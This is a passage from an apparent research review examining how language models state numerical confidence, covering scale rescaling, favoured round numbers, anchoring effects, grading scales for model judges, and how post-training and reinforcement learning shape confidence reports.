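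Models seem to move answers in this way. On [0, 20], 61.3% of GPT-5.2's reports on MMLU are multiples of five. On the ordinary scale, 40.8% of its reports were 95. Exact rescaling would turn these into 19s, so at most 59.2% of reports could be multiples of five. Some of those answers must therefore have moved to a value other than 19, most plausibly 20 or 15. A 20 is high under both cut-offs and a 15 is low under both, so either move could change which answers count as high or low.

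The cut-off could therefore explain the whole average advantage, but some evidence suggests that favourite numbers crossing it are not the only cause. If they were, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B should gain least, because they most often report 100, which stays high on every scale after rescaling. Instead, their meta-d′ rises by 0.10 and 0.12, more than that of the two LLaMA-4 models, which favour 90 and gain 0.08 and 0.03. Less common reports from Gemini and Qwen may have crossed the cut-off, or the shorter scale may have helped these two models.

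Publishing AUROC for each scale would largely settle the question, because AUROC uses every reported value and needs no cut-off. Dai and Wang give it only for [0, 100]. Fleming and Lau point out that AUROC depends partly on task performance, but this isn't a problem when the same model gets almost the same number of questions right on each scale. Meta-𝓘 could also be used. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) defines it as the amount of information that confidence reports carry about whether the answers are right. It increases with the number of levels that a person uses correctly, so a fine scale would score higher if its extra detail were useful.

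### Other evidence for the shorter scale

Dai and Wang also report lower calibration error on [0, 20] for all six main models. It falls from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. The improvement depends on the bins but not on the cut-off for high confidence. With equal-width bins on MMLU, the error falls by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.033 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. With equal-mass bins, it falls by only 0.003 for each, so most of the improvement for these two models comes from how the bins divide the reports. An overconfident model can also lower its calibration error by giving lower numbers in general, without getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

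The variety of the reports is better evidence that the scale changes behaviour. GPT-5.2's entropy on MMLU is 2.85 bits on [0, 20], the same as if it chose evenly among about seven values. The published entropy for [0, 100] is too low, as noted earlier, but the reported shares imply between 1.9 and 2.6 bits, which is still less than on the shorter scale. GPT-5.2 thus makes more distinctions when it has fewer numbers to choose from, probably because most of the numbers near the top of [0, 20] are not round. AUROC is again needed to measure whether the additional distinctions track correctness.

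The advantage of [0, 20] persisted when the set-up changed. At temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1, the M-ratio on MMLU was higher with [0, 20], by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster lowered its M-ratio by 0.01 on both scales, so the difference remained 0.03. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one prompt or on always printing the most probable number. But they all use the same measure, so they can't show whether the cut-off produced the advantage.

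One of Dai and Wang's prompt changes reversed the endpoint labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 on [0, 100] and from 0.97 to 0.94 on [0, 20]. If they reversed the reports back before calculating the ratio, GPT-5.2 must have switched to low numbers for its better answers, which would be strong evidence that it follows the labels. If they used the ordinary normalization, GPT-5.2 must have ignored the labels and kept giving its better answers high numbers. The published results for this condition contain only the ratios, so the individual reports are needed to tell which explanation is right.

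The gains also vary less across datasets than expected. For three of the six main models, the gain in M-ratio from [0, 100] to [0, 20] is identical to two decimal places on all three datasets, and for the other three it varies by 0.01. With the datasets combined, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's gain in meta-d′ runs from 0.03 to 0.14, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about 0.03 either way in the M-ratio. The uncertainty on a single dataset should be larger, so chance alone should make the gains differ by a few hundredths. This uniformity and the impossible AUROC and entropy values in the baseline are good reasons to examine the individual reports before adopting the recommendation. Dai and Wang say the project page offers the paper, its source text, the figures and citation data, but they don't mention a file of individual reports.

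### Decimals and words

Kim and Kang asked five open models to state the probability of being right as a number from 0.0 to 1.0, then repeated the experiment with an integer percentage from 0 to 100 as a check. Their main finding hardly changed. The comparison between stated confidence and token probability still depended heavily on the text before the answer. The average shift in the gap between the two went from 0.287 to 0.274 in calibration error and from 0.189 to 0.210 in AUROC.

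This shows that one conclusion about confidence holds in both formats. It does not show which format better separates right answers from wrong ones, because the shift combines stated confidence with token probability. The change of prompt also made Llama-3-8B often leave out the label that should precede its confidence, so Kim and Kang could keep only 26% of its answers, versus at least 99% for each other model. A difference between two scales can therefore come partly from which answers are kept after the format changes.

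*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) proposes replacing numerical scores with hedges such as "probably" and "might", arguing that people don't normally communicate with scores from 0 to 100. To measure the confidence that hedges convey, it provides a large set of them with confidence scores assigned by human annotators. These scores reflect how people read the words, so a model's tendency to report 95 can't affect them directly.

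A model may still have favourite phrases. Ghosh and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models choose among five phrases, and the models' stated confidence stayed close to their average accuracy whether an answer was right or wrong. Favourite phrases are also harder to detect than favourite numbers, because a list of phrases has no endpoints that researchers can move to see whether the model's answers change.

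## Do scales and stray numbers also distort judgements whose right answer is known?

When a model's confidence reports change with the scale, it is hard to tell which are wrong, because nobody knows how confident the model should have been in any single answer. Other numerical judgements have a right answer that we can calculate. If an unusual range makes those less accurate, it could also distort confidence reports, even when the model's self-assessment is sound, because both tasks involve turning a judgement into a number on the scale.

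*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) is the most direct test of this question. The paper has a single author and has not gone through peer review, but Jhang preregistered the main scale experiment.

### Probability problems on a scale that ends at 13

The problems call for Bayes' theorem, which combines how common something is with how reliable the evidence for it is. Suppose that 10% of machines have a fault, and that a test flags 90% of the faulty machines but also 10% of the sound ones. The probability that a flagged machine is faulty is

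(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50.

The right answer is therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 13 and 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 15. If only 1% of machines had the fault, the probability would be 8.3%, and the right answers on the two smaller scales would be 1.08 and 1.25.

Four models answered 16 scenarios on each of these three ranges without a reasoning mode: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma 4 26B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, and Spark X2.6. The figures in each problem (the "cues") were either percentages or frequencies, such as 1,000 out of 10,000. Each model answered every scenario twice for each combination of range and cue format, which gave 128 answers per combination and 768 in total. Jhang converted every answer to points out of 100 and measured its distance from the correct probability.

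| Cues in the problem | Range | Rise in average error over [0, 100] | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | [0, 13] | 6.8 points | 4.3 to 9.2 |
| Percentages | [0, 15] | 6.8 points | 4.9 to 8.8 |
| Frequencies | [0, 13] | 8.2 points | 5.7 to 10.5 |
| Frequencies | [0, 15] | 11.5 points | 7.6 to 16.1 |

Error rose on both small ranges, [0, 13] and [0, 15], whether or not the problem used frequencies. It seems to have risen more with frequencies, but the evidence is weak. The extra rise was 1.3 points on [0, 13] (interval −1.5 to 3.9) and 4.7 points on [0, 15] (the interval just includes zero).

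Rounding can't explain the increase. One step on [0, 13] equals 7.7 points out of 100, so rounding an estimate to the nearest whole number moves it by at most 3.8 points, and typically by about half that. On [0, 15] the maximum is 3.3 points. The lower ends of all four intervals exceed these limits. The models must have made worse estimates on the small ranges or converted good estimates badly.

A small pilot suggests that converting an answer to the scale adds error. Jhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 7 and, separately, on the same eight values written as percentages (0%, 14.29%, 28.57% and so on). The two scales are equally coarse, but the average error was 6.09 points with the whole numbers and 3.71 with the percentages. Each condition had only six answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

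### Fewer copied numbers, but not less copying

A common mistake on these problems is to repeat a number from the question, such as answering 90 because the test detects 90% of faults. Jhang had reason to expect less of this on small ranges because of an earlier exploratory experiment with Qwen3-8B. On the ordinary scale, 14 of the model's 32 answers to Bayesian problems (44%) matched a number in the question. On [0, 13], only 9% did, and the model's average error fell from 32.9 to 21.4 points.

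The preregistered experiment confirmed only the drop in exact matches, although error still rose. With percentages in the problem, 40 of 128 responses (31%) contained an exact match on [0, 100], compared with 1 on [0, 13] and 2 on [0, 15].

Exact matching is a poor measure of copying when the scale changes. A model that copies the 10% from the question and converts it correctly to [0, 13] will write 1.3, which doesn't count as an exact match. Jhang therefore also compared the answers with the question's numbers after converting both to percentages. On this measure, the small ranges made no reliable difference. With percentage cues, matches rose by 2.3 points on [0, 13] and 1.6 on [0, 15], and both intervals include zero.

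With frequencies, exact matches fell from 7 of 128 to none on both small ranges. This was inevitable, because the smallest number in those problems was 22 and the scales ended at 13 or 15. Some of the matches on the ordinary scale may also have been coincidence rather than copying, since a model that tends to give round numbers will sometimes produce figures such as 10% and 90%.

The same caution applies to confidence. A model that reports 95 on [0, 100] can't give that number on [0, 73] without breaking the range, so the absence of 95s there doesn't show whether the model has adjusted its judgement.

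### What changes when a model can calculate

The exploratory experiment also included gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. All the models could use decimals, and the ranges ended at 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100. The models solved Bayesian problems and simpler mixture problems, such as finding the overall success rate when 60% of people are in one group, 40% are in another, and the success rate in each group is known. The table gives average errors in points out of 100 for three of the ranges.

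| Model | Bayesian, [0, 13] | Bayesian, [0, 15] | Bayesian, [0, 100] | Mixture, [0, 13] | Mixture, [0, 15] | Mixture, [0, 100] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 15.1 | 14.0 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 15.1 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.4 | 25.6 | 32.9 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 10.7 |

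The reasoning model's average error stayed below 0.5 points on all five ranges. The other four models had their lowest errors on the mixture problems when the scale ended at 100. Their results on the Bayesian problems are less regular, perhaps because three of them were already so inaccurate on the ordinary scale that an unusual range could hardly make them worse. Each figure is based on at most 32 answers across four ways of asking.

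Model size is probably not the main reason for the gap. Nemotron also has about 120 billion parameters, but it ran with its reasoning switched off and missed the Bayesian answers by more than 20 points. The prompts asked for only numbers in a fixed format, so the models without a reasoning mode could not write out the arithmetic. The reasoning model could, and four of its 280 responses show this because they broke off in the middle of long calculations with fractions, before reaching a final answer. All four were on ranges ending at 13, 15 or 23. Jhang counted them as invalid, so the low errors describe only completed responses.

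Experiments that give the same models room to calculate provide better evidence. In another preregistered experiment, the four models from the main scale test missed the Bayesian answers by an average of 5.05 points when they gave a single estimate, and by 0.76 points when the prompt asked them to break down the arithmetic first. Qwen3-8B's average error on the ordinary scale was only 0.02 points on base-rate problems with clearly laid-out figures, when the prompt allowed text before the final line. These comparisons show how much it helps models to work through a problem before giving a probability. Only the reasoning model's results show that a model with room to work can also express the answer on an odd scale.

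This affects how to interpret a model's failure to rescale its confidence. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, Dai and Wang's prompts did not let models write out their working. Under similar conditions, Jhang's models misplaced quantities that have a definite value. A model that reports 95 on [60, 100] might therefore have estimated a 95% chance of being right but failed to convert it to 60 + 0.95 × 40 = 98. Letting the model write out that calculation before it reports its confidence would test this. If it then reported 98, the original error was in the arithmetic. If it still reported 95, it would be harder to attribute that answer to poor arithmetic rather than a preference for the number.

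### Models that grade text

Developers use language models to grade the output of other models, which also requires choosing a scale. These tasks don't have a correct answer in the way that a Bayesian problem does, but the models' grades can be compared with human ratings.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. Six models scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models could give fractions on all three, so the longer scales did not offer finer steps. Li and colleagues reasoned, much as in the rescaling hypothesis, that if a model simply stretches an internal score to fit the scale, its grades should agree almost perfectly across the three scales once they are all converted to run from 0 to 1.

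They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In terms of variances, it is

ICC = items / (items + scales + residual),

where "items" is the variation between the things graded, "scales" is any tendency to grade higher on one scale than another, and "residual" is everything else. A value of 1 means identical grades. An ordinary correlation would miss a constant shift, since it stays at 1 if a model grades everything a tenth higher on one scale, but the ICC falls.

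Agreement between scales was high where the criteria were fairly clear. The six models averaged 0.949 for judging whether text was toxic and 0.958 for moral choices. For open-ended chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, the average was 0.740, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.868 and Mistral-7B at only 0.479. Some of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the scale, because the models ran at temperature 1 and two rounds of grading on the same scale would not have matched exactly either.

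Twelve graduate students then graded 150 of the items on all three scales.

| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average gap, in points out of 100 | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the model panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall and 0–10 the worst. The human raters may account for part of the dip in agreement between models and people at 0–10, because the human panel was least reliable on that scale, while the model panel was most reliable on it. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, but it barely changed among the six women. The best scale also depended on the task. Models and people agreed most on 0–10 for MT-Bench and on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences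 mean the same thing.

The gaps in the table differ by about one point out of 100, far less than the rises of 7 to 12 points in Jhang's experiment. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the ranges of the scales may explain some of the difference. Scales ending at 5, 10 and 100 are common in ordinary text and easy to convert into one another, while ratings out of 13 are rare.

### Numbers that should be ignored

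A model is supposed to take the endpoints of a scale into account. Prompts can also contain irrelevant numbers, which may pull the answer towards them. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and first described it in people.

The usual measure is the anchoring index. One group of answers follows a high anchor and another follows a low one, and the index is the difference between the typical answers divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the answers move as far as the anchors do. Jhang used a version with logarithms, which suits quantities of very different sizes:

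index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, so for a true value of 300 they would be 450 and 200. A model that answered 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one would have an index of 0.20 / 0.81, or about 0.25.

Jhang asked 50 factual questions. In one condition, the prompt gave a number (the anchor), said it came from a random-number generator, and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In another, the prompt said the same number came from a reliable reference source. The last column below shows the share of cases where the model already knew the true value, based on 20 trial answers without an anchor.

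| Model | Index, random number | 95% interval | Index, "reliable" number | Knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.23 | −0.37 | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 0.98 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.49 | 70% |
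| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.09 | 0.43 | 80% |

The intervals are far too wide to conclude from Qwen3-8B's 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b's 0.04 that reasoning protects against anchors. On questions a model can't answer correctly, its answers vary a lot from one call to the next, and the index magnifies the variation. If a model answered 1,000 after the high anchor and 100 after the low one purely by chance, that question alone would have an index of 2.8. Qwen3-8B's result for the "reliable" number also looks like noise, since a real effect would mean that the model moved away from a figure because the source was trustworthy.

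The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are more precise. Both models practically ignored a random number, but their answers moved almost halfway towards the same number when it was presented as coming from a reliable source. That is sensible, although these models often already knew the answer, which makes a random number easy to ignore.

Earlier studies found stronger effects. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built SynAnchors, a set of anchoring questions from which Jhang took 30 of the 50. They put the human index at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and found that most models matched or exceeded it. Larger models were less affected than smaller ones, and reasoning models were the least affected. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found anchoring in simulated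 price negotiations where they told the model playing the seller to anchor the buyer. According to Jhang, reasoning models were less susceptible there too.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, report that stronger models are consistently biased by hints. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to disagree, because Lou and Sun tested whether an effect exists, whereas an index measures how large it is. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o after high and low hints, and counted a model as anchored if its answers differed significantly in the direction of the hints. A strong model that answers almost identically every time can meet this criterion with a small shift, while a weaker model with a larger shift can miss it because its answers vary more.

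A model's confidence seems to affect its resistance to irrelevant numbers, or anchors, more than its accuracy does. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, related the effect of anchors to how strongly a model already favoured its answer. Confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as accurate ones did. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) points out that, by the same result, models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors had more effect than low ones.

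An anchor can shift the probabilities a model assigns to candidate answers without changing the answer it prints. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured these probabilities in six open models and found that anchors mostly shifted them in the expected direction, though by very different amounts.

### Do example values in a confidence prompt act as anchors?

Confidence prompts often contain numbers besides the endpoints of the scale, such as a sample reply with a confidence of 85 or a note that 70 means moderate confidence. None of these anchoring experiments measured reported confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about whether such numbers affect it.

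Some evidence suggests that example values could affect these judgements. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) used short passages of learners' English with a known number of errors, between 3 and 7 in the original sample. Supplying a number in the prompt changed how many errors the models reported. Since that number was also the target for scoring, a model could look more accurate without finding any more errors. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) similarly argues that showing a judge model earlier scores compromises its independence.

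An example value also differs from a random number because it comes from the person asking, who presumably chose it for a reason. A model could therefore take it as a hint about what a normal report looks like. In Jhang's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ignored random numbers but responded to numbers from a source described as reliable, while Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning ignored both. And a model can't avoid the example's influence by looking up its true confidence, as it can with a fact it knows.

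However, a strong preference for one number should make a model hard to anchor. Gemma 4 31B reported 100 almost every time on Kumaran's MMLU-Pro questions, although the prompt mentioned 70. We would expect this from Owusu and Feldman's result if the model strongly favoured 100 from the start. Example numbers may have more influence on models whose reports are spread over several values.

The endpoints are harder to rule out as anchors, because every prompt with a prescribed range contains them. When the range changes from [0, 100] to [60, 100], rescaling moves a report of 95 up to 98, but replacing a low number in the prompt with a higher one could also push the report up. On [0, 73], rescaling and anchoring both predict lower reports. A shift must therefore be the right size, as well as in the right direction, to show that a model has understood the new scale. If high anchors also affect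 confidence more strongly than low ones, the upper endpoint might contribute to crowding at the top of a range.

Example values are easier to test because a researcher can change them without changing the range. If reports averaged 91 with an example of 90 and 87 with an example of 70, the ordinary anchoring index would be 4 / 20, or 0.2. Experimenters who only want to avoid the problem can show the format with a placeholder instead of a number, as Jhang did with "NN%" in the probability prompts.

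## Where do the favoured numbers come from?

A model's tendency to report 90, 95 or 100 must come from its training or from the way it writes numbers. Jhang gives three reasons for experimenting with number scales: some numbers are more frequent in text, people follow conventions when they round, and models split numbers into tokens. Post-training is a fourth possible cause. A "base model" has only learned to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The four causes predict different things:

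- Frequency: a number that is common in the training text may get a higher score in any context. The favourites should already be present in the base model, and they should also appear in other tasks that call for a number.
- Tokenization: some numbers may be easier to produce because of how the model splits them. The favourites should change when the model writes the number out in words. Post-training normally keeps the same tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), so it should leave the favourites alone.
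- Convention: people write "100% sure" and "95% confidence interval", but rarely "93% sure". The favourites should then be specific to statements of confidence, and the model should prefer other numbers elsewhere.
- Post-training: if the training rewards answers that sound confident, reports should rise in words as well as in numbers, and base models should be less extreme.

These causes can also combine. For example, convention could make 90, 95 and 100 the likely candidates, and post-training could then push the model towards the highest of them.

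### Dai and Wang's token analysis

Dai and Wang examined the token probabilities behind the confidence numbers that LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B reported on MMLU. They took the most probable tokens at the point where the model states its number and added up the probability of those that correspond to multiples of five. They then correlated this total with the share of multiples of five among the reported numbers.

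| Model | Probability on multiples of five, [0, 100] | Probability on multiples of five, [0, 20] | Correlation with printed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 92.4% | 67.3% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.1% | 69.8% | 0.91 |

Dai and Wang call this evidence consistent with the hypothesis that the clustering comes from token frequencies in pre-training rather than deliberate self-assessment. But they did not count numbers in any training text, and the correlation can't identify a cause. At temperature 0, a model prints its most probable number, so if multiples of five hold 92% of the probability, it will almost always print one of them. There are rare exceptions, such as a model that prints 92 because it gives 92 a probability of 0.40 and 90 and 95 a probability of 0.30 each. A high correlation is therefore close to guaranteed, whether the probabilities come from token frequencies,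 post-training or a real belief of 95%.

Dai and Wang also do not say which units the correlation compares. Two scales would give only two points for each model, and the correlation between two points is always 1 or −1, so the values of 0.93 and 0.91 must come from smaller units, such as individual answers.

They attribute the lower probabilities on [0, 20] to that scale having fewer familiar round numbers. But multiples of five make up 5 of its 21 integers (24%), a slightly larger share than the 21 of 101 (21%) on [0, 100]. A model that only rescaled its usual answers would also report fewer multiples of five, because 90 would become 18 and 95 would become 19, so the fall itself is no evidence for the frequency account. On MMLU, Qwen3-235B reported 95 in 49.5% of its answers on the ordinary scale, so exact rescaling would leave at most 50.5% on multiples of five. The table shows 69.8%, well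 above this limit, which suggests that some preference for round numbers remains.

The 92.4% for LLaMA-4-Maverick may also overstate its preference for multiples of five. At temperature 1, where the share of each number in the output should match its probability, multiples of five made up only 81.4% of the model's reports on MMLU. The two figures are compatible if 92.4% is a share of the probability on the five most likely tokens, and at least 12% of the total probability lies on other tokens.

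### Is "95" one token or two?

Dai and Wang do not say how either model splits two-digit numbers, although this affects what their percentages mean. If "95" is a single token, its probability is available in one step. If a model writes "9" and then "5", the candidates at the first step are single digits, and only 0 and 5 are multiples of five. Most reports on the ordinary scale begin with a 9 or with the 1 of 100, so a figure like 94.1% could not come from that step alone and would require multiplying the probabilities of successive digits. For example, if "9" has a probability of 0.8 and "5" then has a probability of 0.6, "95" has a probability of 0.48, minus the small chance that the model adds another digit.

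Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, solved this problem in a study of random numbers. For each integer n, the method computes

P(n) = sum over spellings of [product of the token probabilities × probability of stopping].

Without the last factor, the answers "1" and "17" would overlap, because "17" begins with "1". Ansari counted two spellings of each number, with and without a space in front, because many tokenizers treat "17" and " 17" as different tokens with very different probabilities. As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The most common number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and made up 58.7% of the samples. The same calculation would work for confidence reports.

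Tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason models favour certain numbers. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, yet Qwen3-235B most often reports 95 and Qwen3-30B most often reports 100. Tokenization could still have a smaller effect, for instance by making the model produce the first digit of a number before the second.

### Are the favourites simply common in text?

Some of the favoured numbers are common in training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted percentages in the Pile, a large public collection of such text, and found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. It suggests phrases such as "95% confidence interval" and "100% organic" as possible sources, along with computer code. Overall frequency could help explain why some models favour 95 or 100, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models rarely report a confidence of 50.

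The frequency of digits explains the favoured numbers even less well. Under Benford's law, which describes many real-world collections of numbers, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a similar skew in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. It then gave models seven kinds of numerical problem whose correct answers used all digits equally often. The digits the models produced were skewed in much the same way as the text, which is good evidence that frequency can affect a model's output. But a general preference for common leading digits would make models less likely to report 90 or 95.

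Counting only the numbers people use to express confidence might explain the models' preferences better. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) first counted percentages in RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The figure 95% was rare there, although models reported it more often than any other. RACE is large but covers only one kind of text, so its counts may not match those in the much broader text that models learn from. The study also counted phrases such as "X% sure" in Reddit conversations, and concluded that models probably copy the way people exaggerate in conversation. This is the convention account, which requires a number to be common only in sentences that express confidence.

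Post-training can also change the effect of frequency. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, to estimate how common different numbers are. When the two numbers in a prompt differed more in frequency, base models were worse calibrated, but instruction-tuned models were better calibrated. A number's frequency in the training text may therefore predict how a base model behaves but not how the finished assistant does.

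### Models avoid round numbers when they choose at random

Models also favour round numbers in ratings that have nothing to do with confidence. When *CBEval* (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, the grades clustered on multiples of five. If a general preference for round numbers caused this, models should favour the same numbers when the choice is arbitrary.

Ansari's results show the opposite. The study compared how 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions responded when asked for a random integer between 1 and N. In the table, 1.00 means that a group of numbers received the probability it would have if every integer were equally likely. Each figure is a median across models and prompt formats.

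| Numbers | Base, 1–30 | Tuned, 1–30 | Base, 1–100 | Tuned, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| The endpoints, 1 and N | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The first two rows leave out the endpoints. Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as expected by chance, and tuned models almost never chose them. People have a similar habit. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of ten were the least popular choices between 1 and 100.

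When the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B was asked for a random number from 1 to 30, with the start of its reply fixed as "Answer:", it gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. In Cacioli's trivia experiment, the same model nearly always put its confidence at the top of the range. The tokenizer and training text are the same in both tasks, so its favourite numbers must depend on what the number is for. Convention explains this better than how often each number appears overall, since people expect a random number to look irregular and a confidence level to look round.

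Ansari also measured how far each model's probabilities were from uniform, as the share of probability that would have to move to make all integers equally likely. This distance increased after tuning in all 15 pairs, by between 0.115 and 0.831. The number that gained probability varied between pairs. The probability of 17 rose in 10 pairs and fell in 5. In Qwen3-1.7B, the base model's most likely number was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

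If post-training has the same effect on confidence reports, it would explain why each model uses so few values and why different models favour different ones. But Ansari did not test confidence, and some of the difference between the base and tuned models could come from the prompts. The base models saw two worked examples before the question, with the answers 4 and 9, while the tuned models saw only the instruction.

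### What post-training does to stated confidence

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did compare stated confidence before and after post-training. They used six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, the models gave their confidence in each of the four options in turn, either as a percentage from 0 to 100 or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The researchers tested the tuned models both with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Averaged over the six pairs, the calibration errors were:

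| Format of the report | Base model | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrases | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The errors are large partly because three of the four options are always wrong. Percentages were already badly calibrated in the base models, and post-training made them worse. Post-training also increased the errors for phrases, which contain no digits, so a preference for certain number tokens can't be the only cause. But calibration error does not show which values a model favours. The base models may already have clustered at 90 and 95, or may have used the whole scale badly.

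The reward used in training is a likely reason for the increase. Many developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

The study also found that models' stated confidence in an answer averaged 18 points lower when the answer appeared in the user's message than when the prompt presented it as the model's own. A model that wrote 95 purely out of habit would have given the same number both times.

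Models may still be more overconfident when they express confidence in numbers rather than words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it used a numerical scale on which 5 meant certain. The knowledge required was comparable, so much of the difference probably comes from how the model uses the scale.

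Post-training seems to build on a confidence signal that base models already have. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in base models' internal activations that correspond to stated confidence. Moving the activations of the instruction-tuned versions along these directions also raised or lowered their stated confidence, in all three model families tested. Post-training may therefore change how an existing signal becomes a number, although this experiment doesn't show why the number is so often 95.

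### Why further training can preserve the favourites

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence often doesn't break up the clusters. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning has a model produce answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it can't reward a confidence value that the model never tries.

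In one of the schemes they tested, a model that states confidence c (from 0 to 1) earns z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a fixed answer, the push on the raw score of confidence value i is

π_i × (u_i − J),

where π_i is the probability that the model chooses the value, u_i is the average reward for its accuracy as a confidence, and J is the average of that reward over all the values the model might choose.

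Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. Reporting 0.95 then scores −0.5425 on average and reporting 0.40 scores −0.24, so 0.40 is better. If the model chooses 0.95 with probability 0.999 and 0.40 with probability 0.001, the push towards 0.40 is only 0.001 × 0.302, or 0.0003. If it chose 0.40 a fifth of the time, the push would be 0.048, about 160 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B reported confidence below 0.5 less than 5% of the time. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with three different rewards for calibration. Calibration error fell from about 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The model had mostly moved probability among a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without helping it recognize its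 mistakes. On average it used fewer than 5.3 different values in eight attempts at a question. That is still some variety, so the clustering of values near the top of the scale is more of a problem than their number.

Rewarding only correct answers had little effect on confidence. Average calibration error went from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics and from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects. The effect of post-training on confidence therefore depends on what it rewards. The models in this study had already been through post-training, so the experiments show how favoured numbers can survive further training but not how they first arose.

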